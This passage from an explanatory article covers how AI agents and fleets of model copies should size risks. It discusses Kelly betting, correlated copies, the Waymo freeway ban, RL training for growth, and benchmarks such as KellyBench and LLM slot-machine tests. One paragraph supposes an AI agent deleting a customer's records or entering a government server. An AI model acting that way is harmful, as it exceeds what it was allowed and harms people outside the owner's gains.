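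Besides sharing a model, the agents in the second fleet all saw the same list of nine assets: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in these assets, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random. They were also about 1.75 times as likely to pick the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, as the fourth-biggest, which was not. An owner could therefore probably reduce the correlation between copies by showing them different lists, without changing the model.

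Copies' results are also likely to be correlated outside trading. Repeated runs of the same METR task mostly succeeded or failed together, so an owner who assigns ten copies to one hard task may well get ten failures. Ten copies on ten different tasks would probably share fewer errors, but a flaw in a shared tool or instruction could still affect all of them.

### One permit for a whole fleet

Copies can share a loss even when they earn separately. Fares from Waymo's driverless taxis add up rather than compound, but every car in a state depends on the same permission to drive, so losing it would stop them all.

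On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active road closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

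The order applied only in California, but Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had until then allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Incidents involving four cars in two days therefore also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though rides on city streets continued.

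The response was this broad partly because the cars share software, so a fault in how one car recognises a construction zone may be present in all of them. Repairs also spread through the shared software. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in May, and Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the rides were about to resume in the Bay Area at the end of July, after a software update. The November incidents suggest that the update did not fully solve the problem.

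Waymo can regain permission to drive on freeways by showing that its cars detect hazards reliably, so the freeway ban is not an absorbing state. But the regulator has given no timetable. Some companies lose more than freeway access. Cruise, another driverless-car company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper.

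A shared permit changes how much risk each delivery robot should take. A successful direct trip earns 90 points and a safe trip earns 80. Suppose the owner can replace a wrecked robot for free, but the city bans all the owner's robots for the length of one trip after each wreck. An owner with one robot should use the direct route if the chance of a wreck is below about 1 in 17. An owner with 1,000 robots loses 80,000 points in each ban, so the direct route is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 1 in 8,000.

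More copies make it easier for the owner to absorb a loss that affects only one copy, but they also increase the loss that one copy can cause the others. The owner in this example can see this from expected value alone, because nothing compounds. A copy that counts only its own earnings, or maximises its own long-run average, would take the direct route at a risk of 1 in 100. The owner therefore has to include the fleet's losses in each copy's objective or set the route centrally.

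A permit also makes the owner take into account some of the risk to the public. Any of Waymo's cars may hurt other road users, who receive none of the fares, so pooling fares across the fleet does not help them. Waymo says that its cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, a low average crash rate did not prevent the ban, because the regulator was responding to a repeated fault.

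### The small donor's argument

Some donors reason about charity the way the owner of many copies does. Suppose a donor has set aside $50,000 for a cause whose supporters have $100 million between them, and is offered a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. If the donor counts only the $50,000 as relevant capital, the Kelly stake is 2% of it, or $1,000. But if the relevant capital is the cause's $100 million, the Kelly stake is $2 million, so the donor can bet the full $50,000 and lose only about 1% of the expected gain to variance drag.

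This is a good argument for one donor making one bet, provided that the money will go to the cause and that the cause can use an extra $50,000 about as well as the previous $50,000. It can also hold for many donors at once. If 1,000 donors each stake $50,000 on separate coins, they risk half of the cause's money, but their gains and losses largely cancel, and repeating this would make the total grow by about 1% a round.

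If the donors all bet on the same coin, the cause is staking 50% of its capital when the Kelly stake is only 2%. Repeating that bet would shrink the total by about 12% a round. Each donor stakes only 0.05% of the cause's money, so no donor could see the danger from their own share. Copies of one model are particularly likely to make the same bet, because they may find the same opportunity at the same time and judge it the same way.

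The donors must also pool their money. Suppose all 1,000 bet on separate coins, but each stakes everything they have in each of ten rounds before giving. Each donor has a 1 in 840 chance of having anything left, and there is a 30% chance that the cause receives nothing. If they pooled their money after every round, the cause would receive about 22% more than they started with, give or take 12 percentage points. Copies with separate accounts are like donors who wait to pool, unless their owner moves money between them.

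An owner whose whole fortune is in the copies is in the same position as the cause rather than the small donor. If the owner's goal is growth, they should apply Kelly's rule to the total that all the copies stake on each event.

The donor's argument also depends on who bears the losses. When a donor loses the bet, the loss falls on the cause that would have received the winnings. When an AI agent deletes a customer's records or enters a government server, the loss falls on people who would not have shared in its owner's gains. The success of the other 999 copies does not repay them unless the owner compensates them, and money cannot make up for some losses.

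## Do AI agents size their risks as compounding requires?

Compounding determines which stake gives the highest growth, but it doesn't make an agent choose that stake. The agents in the second trading fleet, for example, used the same median leverage in calm and volatile markets. An agent has to learn the right stake in training, work it out from its instructions or get it from a separate program. Experiments with trained agents and language models show that the first two methods often fail, even when a model can write out Kelly's formula correctly.

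### What ordinary training produces

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected sum of rewards, which in the coin toss means staking everything. In 2023, Baumann and colleagues tested what a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), actually learns. PPO tries out actions and gradually makes the more rewarding ones more likely. The agent started with 100, chose what share of its capital to stake on each toss, and received the money it won or lost as its reward.

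After 100,000 training episodes, the learned policy played 100 runs of 1,000 tosses each. The median run ended with 0.00025, a loss of about 1.3% a toss, and the mean was 115. In a second test with a million runs, the mean rose to about 48,000 because the sample included some very lucky runs. But staking everything on every toss has an expected result of about 1.5 × 10²³, so PPO had maximised neither growth nor expected value.

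An algorithm that learns from samples can't capture the whole expected value. The formula for copies with separate accounts implies that the average of even 100,000 all-in runs falls below the expected value after about 110 tosses. Baumann and colleagues think PPO still had enough lucky episodes in training to overrate risky stakes.

They then trained the same algorithm with the change in the logarithm of capital as its reward. The median run now ended with 5,645, and the mean was 15,883. A fixed stake of about 10% would produce almost exactly this median and mean. The Kelly stake of 25% would have given a median of about 50,000, so the new reward made the agent profitable but too cautious. In some training runs, the agent got stuck staking nothing.

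Average-reward learning, an established variant of reinforcement learning, does not solve this problem, even though it maximises reward per step over an endless run. As Baumann and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper, it still takes the expected value of the rewards. In the coin toss, that replaces each uncertain result with a steady gain of 5% of the stake, so staking everything still looks best.

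### Three ways to train for growth

The logarithm works for the coin toss because the designer knows how the game compounds. When nobody knows the rules, the curve that the 2023 paper fits to test for compounding can supply a suitable transformation:

1. Play a run and fit the curve, which gives an estimate *v*(*R*) of how widely rewards vary at each level of accumulated reward *R*.
2. Calculate the transformation *h*(*R*) by integrating 1/√*v*(*R*).
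3. Train the agent on changes in *h* instead of changes in *R*.

Dividing by √*v*(*R*) shrinks the changes where they tend to be large, so changes in *h* are about the same size everywhere. If an agent stakes everything on the coin toss, the typical change is about 0.45*R*, and the integral *h* is ln(*R*)/0.45. Growing from 100 to 150 then adds 0.9 to *h*, and so does growing from 10,000 to 15,000. If returns are additive, *v* is constant, *h* is a straight line and the training goal stays the same.

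With this method, PPO learned a winning policy for the coin toss. The method also improved results in two standard test environments, balancing a pole on a moving cart and moving a jointed arm to a target. But the agent has to complete a run before it can learn the transformation, which rules out algorithms that update at every step. The method also learns only one transformation, and in a more complex environment the right one might depend on the agent's situation and actions.

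Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add growth to the usual objective instead. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × growth rate,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Because the agent can't observe its long-run growth rate, the algorithm estimates it from short windows of *N* steps. It adds up the rewards in a window, takes the *N*th root of the total's absolute value, and restores the minus sign if the total was negative.

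They tested the method on the pole-balancing task and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In Lunar Lander, every version that gave growth some weight had a higher median score than ordinary training, and so did most versions in pole balancing. Mean scores also rose. The developer has to tune both λ and *N*, and so far the method works only if the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions.

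These results are weak evidence about compounding, though, because in pole balancing the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, however many points it already has. The estimate also differs from a true growth rate. An agent that goes from 100 to 144 in two steps and one that goes from 1,000 to 1,440 both grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, but the formula gives 6.6 for the first and 21 for the second. Taking a root makes very large gains count for less, which may be why the method helps. It also makes very large losses count for less, whereas the logarithm makes them count for more.

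Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that leaves the rewards unchanged but has the agent face the same choice many times within an episode, carrying its capital forward. Suppose the agent can keep its capital safe or take a gamble that multiplies it by 1.5 or by 0.6. The gamble is worth taking for its expected value until the chance of the bad outcome reaches 56%, but for long-run growth the limit is 44%. An agent trained on single rounds switches to the safe option near 56%, while one trained over repeated rounds switches near 44%, so with a fair coin only the first would gamble.

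The repetition helps because it makes very lucky sequences so rare that the agent hardly ever encounters them in training. If the agent could calculate the expected value exactly, it would still prefer the gamble at 50%, since expected capital grows by 5% with every repeat. The method therefore depends on a sample that leaves out the luckiest runs, and PPO's losses show that a few such runs can mislead an agent.

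Researchers have tried all three methods only in simple environments such as these, not with an agent managing an actual business or trading account.

### A football season of betting

A language model is usually given money to manage, along with an instruction, after it has been trained. It then has to decide how much to stake using what it already knows about risk, since it rarely learns this from managing the account. *KellyBench*, published in April 2026, tests this with simulated betting on the 2023–24 English Premier League season.

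The agent bets on each of 120 matchdays from a balance that carries over from one to the next. It sees real bookmakers' odds and can build forecasting models from past results and player statistics. Its task is to maximise long-run growth. The reward after each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the balance, so the season's rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting balance. Kelly's strategy maximises the expected value of that sum.

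Five models played the season five times each.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Forecasting error compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

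Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The agents had to place at least one bet every matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny. An agent that started with the same £220 and bet one penny each matchday would have lost at most about 0.5%, which is better than any model's average.

Mean returns understate how badly the models that went broke performed. Gemini's average includes a run that gained a third, which partly offsets its failures. Under the benchmark's own reward, losing everything counts as minus infinity, so one such run would put a model's average below that of any model that survived all five seasons.

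Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule in its reasoning, but many didn't follow it when they placed bets. Nine of the 25 runs had no principled method for choosing stakes. In seven, the model wrote code for Kelly's formula and never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but repeated formatting errors kept it from calling the function. That run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

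### Bad forecasts or bad stakes?

The last column of the table measures how much worse each model's probabilities were than those implied by the odds, on the bets it placed. All five models had worse probabilities than the market, and *KellyBench* names this as the main cause of the losses. If an agent bets in proportion to its own probabilities at fair odds, its capital grows only if those probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. Better bet sizing can't make an agent profitable without an edge, but it can make the losses much smaller.

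Suppose two results are equally likely and the bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each, so a winning bet of £1 returns £1.90. The bookmaker's margin is then 5.3%, the same as in *KellyBench*. An agent that wrongly gives one result a 58% chance calculates a Kelly stake of 11% of its capital, although every bet loses 5% of the stake on average. If it trusts its forecasts completely and bets the full Kelly stake, the median agent has lost about 90% of its money after 200 such bets. If it allows for forecasting errors by betting a quarter of that stake, it has lost about 30%.

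The two models that avoided ruin made smaller forecasting errors than the others, but in some runs they also controlled their stakes better. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after repeated losses. In another, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and placed penny bets for the rest of the season, which is what Kelly's rule recommends for an agent without an edge.

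The researchers also graded the sophistication of each strategy on a 52-point scale they drew up with advice from experts in quantitative betting. About 8% of runs scoring between 11 and 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those scoring five or fewer. The scale awards points for both forecasting and staking, so it doesn't separate their effects. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the scale in advance, its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%, although it didn't follow all of the scale's advice.

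A person with two years' experience modelling football gained 5.1% and placed only 39 bets, while the AI models averaged between 115 and 360. That restraint was sensible, but one season is weak evidence of skill. By the person's own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a cleaner way to separate the two skills. Its system for betting in prediction markets replays stored forecasts while changing only the part that selects and sizes the bets, so any difference in profit must come from that part. The system's code, not the language model, sets each stake at a quarter of the Kelly amount, which also prevents the failure in which a model writes the formula but doesn't use it.

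*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), a later study that measured staking directly, compares each agent's stakes across the tournament's 104 matches with its confidence in the result. The correlation was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude. The paper calls Grok's behaviour "Kelly-like", but Kelly's rule depends on the edge as well as the chance of winning. It stakes nothing on a team with an 80% chance at odds of 1.20, but nearly 7% of capital on a team with a 30% chance at odds of 4.00. The correlation between Grok's stakes and its own estimated edge was only 0.13.

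Claude staked more on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. This may be closer to Kelly's reasoning, but such bets tended to lose, so its forecasts were at least partly at fault. Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, which made its balance the most volatile of the four. If the $100 limit did not change with an agent's winnings, the bets were additive once the agent's balance was comfortably above the limit. Staking close to the maximum would then be right for any bet with a real edge.

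### A slot machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10% on average, and the models could stop at any time. No model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games when every bet was $10, but when the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

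The machine has a negative edge, so leaving at once is best for both expected value and growth. The models took risks that neither criterion justifies, but this experiment can't show whether a model prefers growth to expected value.

Higher limits explain part of the difference, since one $100 bet can end a game. The researchers therefore tested three of the models again, with the fixed bet set to the highest amount allowed in the games where models chose their own bets. Bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common when the model chose the amount.

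A test with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, points to the decision after a loss. When the model chose a bet of up to $70 once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose again each round, it went bankrupt in 85%. With a fixed bet, it often didn't play at all or stopped after its first loss. (An agent that has lost $70 of its $100 also can't afford another $70 bet, which may account for some of the difference.)

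The models also react to losses in the opposite way to Kelly's rule. An agent that follows the rule stakes the same share of its capital if its edge hasn't changed, so it bets less money after a loss. When the six models could choose their bets, they increased the share they staked by an average of 58% after a single loss. With fixed $10 bets, the share rose by 10% because the balance had shrunk.

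In a second game, Lee and colleagues offered the models three losing gambles and a safe exit. The gambles with the highest and lowest variance had the same expected loss. Without a goal, the models strongly favoured the lowest-variance gamble, which suggests some risk aversion. When prompted to set their own goal, they chose the highest-variance gamble more often, and the share of games ending in bankruptcy rose from about 19% to 36%. An instruction to maximise reward made no clear difference.

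Some of this extra risk could be rational for an agent that cares only about reaching a target. A single $100 bet on the slot machine has a 30% chance of turning $100 into $300, while betting $10 at a time has only about an 8% chance. But when prompted to set a target, the models raised it during play in almost half of the games, and large bets don't help an agent reach a target that it keeps raising.

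The six models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are far less capable than the best current ones, so these bankruptcy rates may not carry over. Explicitly telling a model to maximise expected value also narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen bets in most of the models that had one.

### Testing whether an agent notices compounding

People seem to respond to whether gains add or compound. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) gave about 20 participants gambles that changed their money by fixed amounts in one session and by fixed percentages in the other. Participants were more averse to risk when returns compounded, and their choices came close to those that maximise growth.

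The within-person comparison is this design's strength, because a fixed taste for risk wouldn't predict the change. But the sample was small, and people may treat percentages differently from sums of money for reasons unrelated to long-run growth.

No published experiment appears to have made the same comparison with a language model. *KellyBench* uses only compounding bets, and the slot machine offers only bets that an agent should refuse. A direct test could reuse the earlier example, in which an agent with 150 faces a coin toss that wins 50 or loses 40, but add many more tosses. In one version, the amounts would stay fixed and the model would be guaranteed to have enough to cover its losses. In the other, the amounts would scale with its capital. The first toss would be identical in both versions, but three plausible aims would lead to different choices.

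| What the agent maximises | First toss, fixed amounts | First toss, fixed percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capital | Accept | Accept |
| Long-run growth | Accept | Refuse |
| Expected logarithm of capital after this toss | Refuse | Refuse |

An agent that started with more than 200 would accept the fixed amounts under all three aims, so the experiment could not distinguish an agent that maximises growth from one that always values money logarithmically. Telling the model to maximise growth or use Kelly's rule would test whether it can follow advice. To test whether it notices compounding unprompted, the experimenter should explain how the money carries over but not how to respond.

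The experimenter should also judge the model by its bets rather than its explanations, since several models in *KellyBench* explained Kelly's rule and then ignored it. An owner can similarly check a working agent by comparing its stakes before and after losses. If the agent has lost half its capital and still stakes the same amount of money on the same edge, it isn't following Kelly's rule. The owner can then have a separate program calculate the stakes, though the program will still need a realistic estimate of the edge.
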